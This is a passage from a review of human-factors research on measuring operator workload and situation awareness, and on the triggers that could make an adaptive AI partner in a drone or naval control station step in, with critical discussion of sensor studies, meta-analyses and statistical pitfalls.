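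No signal was best in every task. Pupil size worked well on the n-back and in the games but poorly in driving, where Oppelt and colleagues suspect that changing light and constant scanning made it unreliable. Facial expression's excellent results in driving are open to doubt because, on the same n-back test, it scored 0.85 for people in the driving study and 0.54 for those in the gaming study. The researchers suspect that camera position and lighting contributed more to the prediction than load did.

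For driving and the broom game, the "low load" recordings came only from periods of rest. A network could therefore score well on the driving data just by learning to tell whether someone was driving, which an operator station can establish without a sensor.

A score of 0.83 or 0.87 over all the tasks together also sounds better than it would be in practice. With body signals and eye tracking, the networks made an estimate every 20 seconds and classified about 75 percent of the stretches correctly. At the same error rate, about 45 of the 180 estimates a drone station received each hour would be wrong.

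Shorter recordings made the estimates worse. One type of network scored 0.74 with five seconds of signal, 0.79 with 40 and 0.82 with 90. Oppelt and colleagues conclude that their 40-second estimates suit decisions about a whole session or shift, such as when to schedule a break, but not a decision about a single warning. A drone's battery can become critical before such an estimate reflects the operator's current load.

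### Ratings, errors and sensors on the same tasks

The n-back allows a fairly clean test of whether the measures agree, because everyone does the same three levels. Oppelt and colleagues calculated correlations from one set of measurements for each person at each level. The difficulty column compares the easiest level with the two harder ones.

| | Difficulty | Rating | Reaction time | Accuracy |
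|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX rating | 0.69 | – | 0.49 | −0.64 |
| Estimate from sensors | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.19 |

People who rated a level as harder also tended to be slower and less accurate on it. The sensor estimates were only weakly correlated with the ratings (0.24), accounting for about 6 percent of their variation. This is partly because some people's estimates run high at every level, which obscures the changes within each person when everyone's data are pooled. Within individuals, the estimates did rise with the ratings, but that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for difficulty level. The sensors could help identify which level someone was doing, but they added no information about how loaded that person felt at that level. In the drone station, a count of the waiting images would already give the difficulty.

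Yim and colleagues found even less agreement. In their main experiment, 19 people answered questions about charts at three levels of difficulty and filled in the NASA-TLX after each one. The ratings differed significantly between easy questions and the other two levels, but not between medium and hard. The EEG estimates did not differ significantly between any of the levels, nor did they in a separate experiment in which eight people answered 53 questions from a standard test of chart reading.

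Yim and colleagues' explanation is that EEG picks up effort people are unaware of. In some cases, participants gave a low rating while theta activity over the front of the head was high. This is weak evidence because the EEG model used theta waves to decide that load was high, so the method nearly guarantees high theta in those cases. Alpha waves, which the model did not use, showed a partly matching pattern, but the researchers consider alpha less reliable.

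A simpler explanation is that the models did not work on charts. Yim and colleagues trained a separate model for each person on a version of the n-back, using the one-step test for low load and the three-step test for high. The models were 99.4 percent accurate on held-out pieces of the same recordings. But telling apart two recordings of a memory test does not show that the models could detect the effort of comparing bars in a chart. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the harder questions failed to change participants' brain activity or the models failed to detect the change.

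In two smaller studies by the same group, agreement depended heavily on which measures were compared. In the first, four men did memory and arithmetic tasks, and theta activity matched their ratings significantly at only a few electrodes. These matches are weak evidence, because four people will fall in the same order on two measures by chance one time in 24, and the study made more than a hundred comparisons. In the second, ten students did 72 chart tasks without EEG. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 with the time they took and at −0.35 with their accuracy, while time and accuracy were almost unrelated (−0.17). Yim and colleagues describe the link between ratings and time as weak, but 0.69 is about as strong as any agreement in this field.

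Earlier research was just as mixed. Yim and colleagues describe a robotic surgery study in which EEG and ratings followed the same trend, and others in which they matched only for certain electrodes. In a study of forklift training in virtual reality, alpha waves correlated with the physical demand scale of the NASA-TLX, and theta waves with mental demand, performance and frustration. In another virtual reality experiment, Mondellini and colleagues found no significant correlation between EEG and ratings. Making the task harder changed only the ratings, and changing how people experienced the virtual environment changed only the EEG.

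### More than twice as many drones

The trial with delivery drones compared three methods of measuring workload on work similar to this report's example. Researchers at Oregon State University ran it with Wing, a drone delivery company, and analyzed data from six of Wing's trained pilots. Wing's drones make deliveries on their own, while the pilot watches for aircraft and bad weather and decides whether to pause the whole operation.

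Each of the six pilots did two one-hour simulator sessions. In the first, about 30 drones were in the air, flying from 10 bases for three pilots and from 24 for the other three. In the second, all the pilots had 24 bases and an average of 76 drones. The pilots wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and forearm bands, and an algorithm turned the signals into a workload score from 0 to 100. Scores below 20 counted as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload.

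The researchers also forecast the pilots' load with IMPRINT. They changed the program's usual assumption that each extra drone adds the same amount of work, because someone scanning a screen does not have to handle every drone separately. If *a* is the load of watching one drone and *n* the number of drones, their formula is:

load = *a* × (1 + 0.5 ln *n*)

Going from 30 to 76 drones then raises the load of watching them by only about 17 percent.

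| Average load | 27 drones, 10 bases | 31 drones, 24 bases | 76 drones, 24 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPRINT forecast | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Estimate from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |

As the number of drones rose, the forecast workload rose, the sensor estimates stayed flat and the pilots' own ratings fell. Taken at face value, the forecast indicated that these pilots were overloaded, the sensors that they were comfortable, and the ratings that they were underloaded with the larger fleet.

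The levels from ratings and sensors are not really comparable, though. To put the ratings on the same scale, Adams and colleagues added up the seven scores and divided by the maximum of 49. The lowest possible answer was 1, so a pilot who felt no load would still score 7 out of 49, or 14.3 on the new scale. The average of 18.4 corresponds to about 9 out of 49, only two points above the minimum. The limits of 20 and 60 therefore mean something different for ratings than for sensors, and pilots so close to the minimum could hardly report a further fall.

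The direction is also hard to interpret because the session with more drones always came second, when the pilots knew the procedure and looked things up less often. Practice could have lowered the ratings while the extra drones raised them. With so few pilots, the researchers reported only average ratings and did not test whether they differed. They regard the sensors and ratings as fairly consistent, and there is some evidence for this. For example, both tended to start high in the first session and decline until the weather changed.

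Adams and colleagues say that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That claim is too general for a study of six pilots whose main decision was whether to pause a highly automated system. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the four drones often needed the operator to solve a problem, and waiting times were long. A comfortable load score also did not mean that pilots responded promptly. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused operations more than two minutes after a bad weather report appeared.

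### Steady performance, rising strain

Two measures of workload would sometimes diverge even if the instruments were perfect, because people respond to demand in different ways. Researchers call this dissociation. In the most familiar case, the work gets harder and the operator tries harder, so performance stays the same while strain rises.

Suppose the drone operator classifies 95 percent of the images correctly in both the first hour and the eighth, but by the eighth hour rates the workload twice as high and has wider pupils. An AI partner that monitors only accuracy would detect no problem until the operator could no longer sustain the extra effort, while one that monitors only strain might take work away from an operator who is coping.

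The measures can also disagree in the other direction, with low strain alongside poor performance. An operator who stops answering messages may feel better and have a calmer heartbeat while the mission suffers. An operator who has given up on an impossible backlog and one who is bored may both show this pattern, so a system would need data on the backlog to tell them apart.

For this reason, Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, treats workload as something operators regulate, and estimates it by combining signals from the body with the operator's behaviour. The ten students in Yim and colleagues' second small study may have regulated their load by slowing down. Their ratings followed the time they took much more closely than their errors, as one would expect if they took longer on the hard charts to get them right. An operator under time pressure has little room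 to slow down, so errors may appear sooner than in an experiment without a time limit.

### New people and new tasks

A sensor system for a control room has to work on people who weren't in its training data, doing tasks that may differ from the ones it was trained on. Oppelt and colleagues tested this by removing one task at a time from the training data. The table uses the same score as before, where guessing would score 0.5.

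| Task tested | Trained on the same task | Trained only on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| N-back | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.41 |

The loss was moderate for three of the tasks. On driving, the network did worse than guessing, because more often than not it gave a higher load estimate to a stretch of rest than to a stretch of driving. Its confidence also became a poor guide to its accuracy, with the average gap between the two rising from 0.07 to 0.45. An AI partner that relied on these estimates would have offered help at the wrong times, and the confidence values would not have revealed the problem.

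Training on a wider range of tasks did not reliably solve the problem. Networks also scored lower when the task stayed the same but the participants and recording set-up changed. On the n-back, scores fell from 0.79 to 0.69 when networks trained on one study were tested on the other, and from 0.80 to 0.58 in the reverse direction. The researchers could often tell which study a person came from using the features the networks had extracted from the signals. Some of what a network classifies as load may therefore come from the room, the equipment or the particular participants.

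EEG did worse. When Yim and colleagues trained a model on 18 people and tested it on the nineteenth, it was right 50.6 percent of the time on average, which is about chance. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 0 to 99.9 percent, and a manager could not know in advance which operators the model would suit. Training a separate model for each operator avoids this problem, but each operator must then complete a session of easy and hard tasks, and a model that does well on those tasks may not do well on the job.

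Fortune and colleagues' speech estimator correlated very weakly with the correct answers, even for people it had trained on. They present it as able to generalize across people and kinds of teamwork, and tested it on 30 people doing a simulated flight task and 18 working alongside a robot in a mock disaster. The correlation was 0.09 for people it had trained on, 0.08 for new people, and 0.04 and 0.07 when it moved between the two kinds of work. Because the correlation was so low to begin with, these small drops are weak evidence that the estimator generalizes. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.33 for what appears to be the same test on new people, which would still be modest.

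The errors may be partly due to the "correct answers", which came from an IMPRINT model that assumed people would speak at set times. Real participants answered late, thought aloud or missed the call. When Fortune and colleagues kept only the moments at which the model and the voice detector agreed on whether someone was speaking, the errors became much smaller. But, as they partly acknowledge, this removes many of the moments at which the estimator could have been wrong, so it remains unclear how well speech reveals load. Participants in the flight task rated their own speaking load as they worked, but Fortune and colleagues did not check the estimator against those ratings.

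### One workload or several?

The measures may disagree because "workload" is a convenient name for demand, effort, the feeling of strain and spare capacity, which are related but can each change without the others. Alternatively, all four may have something in common that each instrument measures only partly and with a lot of noise. In that case, the remedy is to combine several instruments.

Combining signals helps somewhat. In Oppelt and colleagues' main comparisons, body signals and eye tracking together beat the best single signal in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.033, although only four of those differences were statistically significant. However, adding head and body movements to the full set lowered the overall score from 0.87 to 0.83.

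These gains don't show that the signals share a common component, because the networks were learning to recognize task difficulty, and unrelated signals can each help with that. Mondellini and colleagues' result fits the first reading better. If ratings and EEG were two noisy measures of the same thing, a change that affected one should tend to affect the other, but each responded to a different change. The result is not decisive, because a single experiment could produce that pattern by chance.

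The first reading is safer for a designer to work from, because a combined score can hide the information needed to choose the right help. If the AI partner can take over images, the useful measures are the length of the queue and how much the operator has to look at. If the AI can recommend a break, strain and fatigue matter more, and a rating every half hour may be enough.

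## How is situation awareness measured, and does it predict performance?

Researchers mostly measure situation awareness by asking operators what they know, because a workload score cannot show whether the drone operator knows that drone four is running out of power. The tests differ in when researchers ask the questions, whether operators can look at their screens while answering, and who judges the answers.

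### Questions during a freeze

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed. The researcher stops a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens, asks about the situation and compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation at that moment. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark (2025) used questions of this kind in a flight simulation where people managed fuel tanks alongside other tasks. The table pairs their examples with questions for the drone station.

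| Level | Flight simulation | Drone station |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Is this pump switched on? | Is drone four's battery below 40 percent? |
| 2. Comprehension | Is the fuel in this tank rising or falling? | Can drone four still get home against the wind? |
| 3. Projection | Will this tank fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds? | Will there be a gap in the search line in six minutes? |

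To answer the comprehension question about the tank, a participant has to know the state of every pump connected to it and how their effects combine.

To write good questions, researchers first have to analyze the operator's goals and the information each goal requires. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that cover at least 477 studies, recommends 10 to 15 questions per freeze, three to six minutes between freezes, and no freeze longer than two minutes. It also advises against adding together scores from different levels of situation awareness. With a combined score, an operator who saw everything and understood nothing could get the same total as one who saw half and understood it.

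Critics object that SAGAT may test memory more than awareness, and that its questions can prompt people to recall something they were not using. The method may also underrate experts. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, argue that a better mental picture tends to hold less unnecessary detail. An experienced operator might not remember the exact battery level because they only need to know that there is enough to get home.

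Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found that SAGAT did not depend too heavily on memory, and that none of the 11 studies that checked whether it disrupted performance found any disruption. The questions could still change awareness itself. An operator asked about batteries at the first freeze may watch them more closely before the second.

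### Questions without a freeze, and self-ratings

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a researcher questions operators while they keep working with their screens on. The researcher asks one question at a time, such as which drone will have to turn back first, and records the answer and how long the operator takes to give it. An operator who already knows the answer, or knows where to look for it, should respond sooner. Operators can put off a question until they are ready, so that it doesn't interfere with urgent work.

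However, a slow answer can mean either poor awareness or a busy operator. Endsley found that SPAM scores were confounded with workload, and that the questions caused problems with performance or workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked for them (40 percent).

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, leaves the judgement to the operator. After the task, operators rate the demand on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The short form combines the three ratings:

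awareness = U − (D − S)

Suppose an operator rates understanding at 5 out of 7, supply at 5 and demand at 6 during a rush. The score is 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. If demand falls to 2 after the rush and the other ratings stay the same, the score doubles to 5 − (2 − 5) = 8, even though the operator reports the same understanding of the situation.

A more basic problem is that people cannot report what they have missed. An operator who never saw the battery warning has no reason to rate their own awareness as low. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation, which Endsley explains by arguing that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

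None of the three tests suits an AI partner that has to track an operator's awareness during real work. SAGAT requires pausing the task for questions, which is impossible when the operator has six drones in the air. SPAM adds a task, and operators will postpone its questions when they are busiest, which is when the answers would be most useful. SART is collected after the task, which is too late. SAGAT and SPAM also require someone to know the right answers. A simulation contains a record of which boat is the target, but at sea that is what the operator is trying to find out. Some researchers have instead tested awareness live by checking whether operators detect changes on a display, and others have tried to infer it from sensors.

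### Inferring awareness from eyes and brain signals

Eye tracking can provide evidence of situation awareness, because an operator who never looked at the battery display cannot have read it. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 articles that compared sensor readings with a direct test of awareness. They found that awareness correlated with aspects of gaze that people control, such as how often and how long they look at something. Heart measures gave mixed results. EEG results were consistently positive but came from too few studies to support a strong conclusion.

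Support for eye tracking is also patchy. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, only four of the ten articles that used SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation with any gaze measure. Gaze also mainly indicates perception, because an operator can look straight at a reading without understanding it.

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, looked for a brain signal related to awareness and not just to workload. Participants did simulated flight tasks at three levels of difficulty and, in a fourth condition, only monitored the automation. The researchers recorded EEG from 29 people and used fNIRS, a light-based method, to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 24. Eighteen people were in both groups.

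The EEG engagement index predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers accounted for workload, task difficulty, performance and differences between people. The index is usually the strength of beta waves divided by the combined strength of alpha and theta waves. The fNIRS signal did not correlate with the scores.

The EEG result supports treating awareness as separate from workload, but it does not show that a system could measure one operator's awareness at a given moment. The study's 76 percent accuracy was for distinguishing people who were doing the tasks from people who were only monitoring. A drone station already has a record of which tasks its AI partner is doing. Awareness scores were about half as high during monitoring, so a designer could assume lower awareness whenever the automation is doing the tasks and be right on average without using EEG.

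Smith and colleagues tried to predict situation awareness scores. Thirty-one people, seven of whom had flown aircraft, wore six kinds of sensor during a 24-minute simulation. The simulation stopped 12 times for 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. Participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six, where guessing alone would average three. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 62 percent of the answers.

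The table shows how well three types of model predicted scores that the researchers held back. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average score.

| Awareness | One model using all six sensors | A model for each sensor, combined | EEG and eye tracking, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
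| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| All levels together | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

When Smith and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores and retrained the models, the results fell below 0. The signals therefore contained some information about awareness, but the researchers caution that it may not yet be useful for real-time interventions.

The results also call for caution because each score was an average over three successive stretches of the simulation, about six minutes in all. One of those stretches came after the moment in question, and a system in a real station could not wait for it. The held-back scores also came from the same people as the training scores, and neighboring averages shared some of the same answers. The models may partly have learned to recognize which participants generally scored well, and the shuffling test would not have revealed this.

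Shen, Clark and colleagues (2026) tried the simpler problem of classifying awareness as high or low, apparently with the same data, in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*. For projection, their model did not significantly beat a rule that always gave the same answer, although it did for the other two levels. Yet Smith and colleagues had found projection the easiest of the three levels to predict. If the ranking of the levels depends on the method of analysis, a designer can't rely on these estimates to decide whether an operator needs a louder alarm, an explanation or a forecast.

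### Four reviews of the evidence

A measure of situation awareness, however accurate, is of little use to an AI partner unless it helps predict performance. Endsley reviewed 243 studies of SAGAT, SPAM and their variants and concluded that the two tests predict performance equally well. Bakdash and colleagues (2021), based mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, examined a wider range of awareness measures and reached a less favorable conclusion. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) is a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2024. The table compares these three with the 2026 review of reviews.

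| Review | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endsley | 243 studies | Tests detected expected differences in 94% of studies for SAGAT, 73% for other questions asked during the task and 64% for SPAM |
| Bakdash and colleagues (2021) | 678 correlations from 77 papers | Average correlation with performance of 0.26; plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60 |
| *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* | 265 effect sizes from 87 studies | Moderate positive association with performance |
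| *Measuring Situation Awareness* | 14 reviews covering 38 measurement tools | SAGAT has the most evidence of validity; evidence for most tools is limited |

The 94 percent in the first row is the share of studies in which SAGAT detected a difference that the researchers expected, such as one between two displays. It does not mean that SAGAT can identify 94 percent of operators who have lost track of the situation. The figure covers only the 64 studies that used the test as intended. Across all 152 studies, it was 85.5 percent.

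The results of the two meta-analyses of performance are closer than their wording suggests. Bakdash and colleagues call the average link weak and the 2026 analysis calls it moderate, but by a common convention a correlation of 0.3 counts as medium. Both differ more from Endsley's review, in which the correlations averaged 0.46.

### How selecting significant results inflates a correlation

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) found that Endsley had arrived at those higher correlations by averaging only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so.

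This rule sets a minimum for the average. The papers had a median of 24 participants, and in a study of that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be nearly significant and about 0.34 to be significant. If all the studies had 24 participants, the average of the selected results could not be lower than about 0.27, even if awareness and performance were completely unrelated.

Endsley also gave each paper a score for predictiveness, and a paper received full marks if it contained at least one significant positive result. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.29. A single test with 24 people then has a 41 percent chance of reaching significance. The median paper reported three correlations, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is:

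1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79

Even if the true correlation were zero, a paper with three tests would get full marks 14 percent of the time, and one with ten tests 40 percent of the time. A paper can therefore score high just because the researchers measured many things.

Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the papers in Endsley's review and included every correlation they reported. Endsley's selection rule had excluded 124 of these 241 correlations. Including them lowered the average correlation between situation awareness and performance from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers gave no figures for another 139 results that were not statistically significant.

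Endsley was selective because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. Knowing which sector drone two is in may not help anyone classify an image, so a near-zero correlation between that knowledge and classification performance would not count against the theory. But researchers have to decide before they see the results which kinds of awareness should correlate with which measures. If they treat a pair as relevant only when its correlation is significant, almost no result could count against the theory.

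### What a correlation of 0.26 means for a designer

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The square of 0.26 is about 0.07, so measured awareness accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. The other 93 percent reflects other factors, including skill, luck and measurement error.

If awareness and performance scores both follow a bell curve, this relationship implies that about 42 of every 100 operators with below-average awareness will still perform better than average, compared with about 58 of every 100 with above-average awareness. A system that stepped in whenever awareness was below average would therefore help many operators who were doing well and miss many with above-average awareness who were not.

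The correlation also varies widely around the average from one setting to another. About 70 of the 100 more aware operators would perform better than average if the correlation were 0.60, but only about 45 would if it were −0.15. Without testing, a designer would not know which figure applied to a new drone station.

The true link may be stronger than 0.26, because noise in either measure weakens a correlation. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a study of nursing students in which the reliability of SAGAT ranged from only 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 would mean a score without noise. If awareness and performance scores both had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as 0.26. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the AI partner, which would have only the noisy score to use.

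Automation can also hide the link between situation awareness and performance. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1995 observation that pilots can perform well under automation with very little awareness. As long as the AI partner labels every boat correctly, the team will do well whatever the operator knows. The operator's awareness matters when the AI makes a mistake, so an experiment with few AI mistakes could find almost no correlation between awareness and performance, and that result would be weak evidence about safety.

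The relationship between situation awareness and performance may also be curved, in which case an ordinary correlation would understate it. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, studied 39 F/A-18 pilots flying in groups of four. They avoided freezing the simulation by asking their questions in the debriefing, where an instructor replays the mission. They then compared each pilot's account of critical moments with the recording. Teams with more accurate awareness did better on some measures of kills and losses, but further gains in accuracy brought less benefit as accuracy rose.

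If the same holds in a drone station, raising an operator's accuracy from 40 to 60 percent would help more than raising it from 80 to 100. The AI partner could then ignore small differences among well-informed operators and look for those who had lost track of most of the situation. The evidence is limited, because the pilots answered after the fight and hindsight may have improved their accounts.

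Building awareness also takes time. Mansikka and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment on emergency command in which teams with high awareness did not always perform well, because those that took too long to understand the situation had less time to act on it. An operator who spends two minutes working out why a fishing boat has turned off its lights may answer every question about the boat correctly but lose a drone in the meantime.

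### Is it an explanation or a label?

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human factors researchers too often treat everyday ideas about the mind as scientific explanations. Their main example is complacency, the idea that people stop checking automation because they trust it too much, but critics make the same objections to situation awareness. They say that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

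Suppose the drone operator fails to call back drone four and it crashes. An investigator concludes that the operator lost situation awareness, and cites the failure to call back the drone as evidence. This conclusion only restates the failure. It would be more useful to know that the warning was in small type, or that the operator had not looked at that corner of the screen for four minutes.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports Dekker's later warning that investigators can use the label "situation awareness" in hindsight to accuse people of "losing" it, when the causes may be the design of the screens or the organization of the work.

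Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens answered these criticisms in 2008. They argued that many experiments support the concept of situation awareness, that it is distinct from performance, and that researchers can measure it through behavior, physiology and self-reports. They also rejected the charge that the concept is unfalsifiable.

SAGAT can avoid the circular argument because the researcher can ask about the battery before the drone crashes and score the answer regardless of what happens next. If the operator knew the battery level but failed for another reason, such as a slow menu, the score could be evidence against the explanation that poor awareness caused the failure. This was not possible in the investigator's account.

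Endsley also defends the measurements as a diagnostic tool, since failures at different levels of situation awareness need different remedies and a performance score alone would not distinguish them. This argument is reasonable for testing a display in a simulator, where researchers can ask dozens of questions. It is much weaker for a live system that has only sensor estimates, which do not yet separate the levels reliably.

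The critics are right about the investigator's use of the term, but a properly designed test is not circular, as the defenders argue. Still, being able to measure awareness separately doesn't show that it matters much. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) conclude that interventions that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that major theories of situation awareness may need revision. Dekker and Hollnagel propose paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. In the drone station, a computer could record whether the operator checks each battery in time, without having to infer what the operator is aware of.

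### Awareness in a team of people and machines

Stanton and colleagues describe awareness as belonging to the whole system, rather than to one operator as assumed so far. In this view, often called distributed situation awareness, people hold some of the knowledge a task requires, the rest is stored in devices, and the right part has to reach whoever needs it.

Their example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The aircraft's systems lost reliable information about its speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why, or what control inputs the situation required. A test of the pilots alone would show that they were confused, but would miss the earlier equipment failure and the lack of any explanation from the equipment to the crew.

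In the drone station, the AI partner might have calculated that drone four must turn back within three minutes to get home, while the operator knows that headquarters has just made the drone's sector the top priority. Each has accurate information about their own part of the work, but neither can make a good decision about the drone without both facts. Testing the operator and the AI partner separately would not reveal the problem.

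Researchers can score a team's situation awareness in several ways. Under Endsley's definition from the first section, they check whether each member knows what their own job requires. They can also measure shared awareness, which the National Academies describe as having the same awareness of the things that members' jobs have in common. But members can agree and both be wrong, for example if the AI partner mislabels the target as a fishing boat and the operator accepts the label. Mansikka and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing what each pilot believed with the recording of the mission.

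According to the National Academies, the operator and the AI partner may both need to keep track of the work, each other and themselves. For the drone station, an ordinary SAGAT test might not check whether the operator knows which drones the AI partner is steering and how reliable its labels are in fog. It might also leave out whether the AI partner has a record of which warnings the operator has acknowledged, and whether it detects when it is working with a kind of image it often gets wrong.

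Tests of a whole system's situation awareness are much less developed than tests of an individual's. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools for testing whole systems, and the methods that studies described usually modeled awareness rather than measuring it directly. One method draws a network of the pieces of knowledge in use and the links between them. Such a diagram can show that the battery forecast never reached the operator, but an AI partner would still need a rule for deciding when a missing link is dangerous.

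De Greef and Arciszewski's naval design compares the machine's picture of the situation with the crew's. This suggests a way to test situation awareness during the work without pausing it or using a sensor. But the test covers only what the operator has entered into the system. An operator who has forgotten a drone won't enter anything about it, so there will be no entry to compare with the machine's picture.

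## What should make the AI step in?

A trigger is the event, measurement or prediction that makes the AI partner step in or step back. In the drone station, the designer could have the AI partner turn a drone around when its battery has just enough charge to get home, or take over the image queue whenever the operator's estimated workload passes a limit. Either rule will sometimes interrupt an operator who is coping and sometimes leave a struggling one without help. Adjusting a rule to reduce one of these errors usually increases the other.

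### Five kinds of trigger

Drawing on earlier research, de Greef and Arciszewski list five kinds of trigger. The table applies them to the drone station.

| Trigger | Example | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A drone reaches the last point from which it can get home | Needs no estimate of the operator's state | Ignores whether the operator is already dealing with the problem |
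| Operator performance | Replies to headquarters take longer than usual | Uses data the station already records | Reacts only after performance has dropped |
| Physiology | The operator's pupils widen and stay wide | Can reveal extra effort before errors appear | Lags behind the load, and can indicate strain in an operator who is coping |
| Model of the operator | The images due in the next five minutes will take 75 seconds of work a minute | Can forecast overload | Misses skill, fatigue and the operator's own choices |
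| Combination | The forecast is high and replies are slow | One signal can correct another | Needs a rule for when the signals disagree |

Some models infer what the operator is trying to do from a pattern of actions, rather than estimating workload. If the drone operator zooms in on a boat and then opens the controls of the nearest drone, such a model would predict that the operator is about to take a closer look at the boat. The AI partner could then hold back a suggestion to send that drone elsewhere.

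Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify triggers separately from the changes a system can make in response. This is useful because a trigger can be good enough for one response but not another. A rough guess that the operator is busy may justify delaying a routine message, but not taking over a drone.

A trigger that combines mission events with the operator's gaze can be fairly simple. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 people, mostly students with military training, commanded a simulated convoy mission while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander did not notice within three seconds, a message or a flashing box appeared. If the commander was already looking at the right place, nothing appeared.

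Scores were higher on average with the cues, but only people who had the cues in their second mission clearly improved. Practice could explain this, because if practice and the cues raised scores equally, the gains would add up for people who had the cues second and cancel out for people who had them first. A more serious limitation is that the comparison mission had no cues, so the experiment cannot show whether waiting for a missed glance works better than displaying every warning immediately. The cues also did not significantly change how quickly commanders made their first decision after an interruption.

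### Relief and a safety net on a warship

The Dutch naval system combines several triggers, and its designers have published enough detail to follow how they work. The ship's computer keeps a record, called a track, of each ship and aircraft that the sensors detect. Someone has to work out what kind of craft each one is, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, and whether it poses a threat, and then keep watching it. De Greef and Arciszewski divide this work by track, so the system can relieve the crew by taking over a task such as identification for some tracks and leaving the rest to the crew.

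The machine can take over a track quickly because it independently assesses every track, even those the crew is handling. The level of automation, from advice through consent and veto to system, determines what the machine does with its assessment.

Suppose that, at the consent level, the crew has labeled a ship neutral, and new sensor data leads the machine to classify it as suspect. The system signals the difference, and the officer changes or confirms the label. If the officer had already labeled the ship suspect, the system would not signal.

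The system has separate triggers for two kinds of help, which de Greef and Arciszewski call global and local aiding. Global aiding provides general relief when the crew is overloaded, and local aiding is a backup for when the crew has missed a single track.

The safety net depends on how much time is left before someone must act. For an approaching object, the designer can convert this time into a distance:

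trigger distance = critical distance + speed × time needed to respond

Suppose, with invented figures, that the crew needs 60 seconds to deal with an unidentified aircraft or boat and must finish before it comes within 10 kilometers. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 15 kilometers in that time, so the system has to step in when it is 25 kilometers away. A boat moving at 15 meters per second covers only 900 meters, so the system can wait until it is 10.9 kilometers away. De Greef and Arciszewski's critical distances include the range by which the crew must have identified a track, the range by which it must have engaged a hostile missile, and the minimum range at which a weapon can be used.

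This trigger works even if the crew is not overloaded. An officer may not have acted on a track because they were distracted or judged it harmless when it first appeared. They may also be deliberately postponing a decision with serious consequences, such as whether to treat an aircraft as hostile. The computer can be unable to distinguish an oversight from a deliberate delay, since in both cases nobody has acted on the track. A warning is safe in either case, but automatic action could override a deliberate decision to wait.

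To provide general relief, the system must estimate how the crew is coping. Its performance model uses the number of differences between the two views and the officer's average response time to signals. If both are rising, the officer is probably falling behind. The load model uses the total number of tracks and the number of difficult ones, two measures the researchers had tested on students. When the estimates indicate overload, the system takes over the tasks the officer can give up with the least loss of awareness, and returns them when things are quieter.

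The two models complement each other. Slow responses suggest overload when there are 30 tracks on the screen, but distraction when there are only a few, in which case taking tracks away would not help much. The load model can also estimate future load. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, propose extending each track's course into the future and counting how many will enter the officer's sector in the next few minutes.

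### Do the naval triggers detect overload?

The same paper tested a simple performance trigger on recordings of warfare officers at work. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average to respond to a signal, with a standard error of 3 seconds. The threshold was the sum of the two, 35.9 seconds. In one scenario of about 25 minutes, the officer took longer than that to respond to seven of 21 signals.

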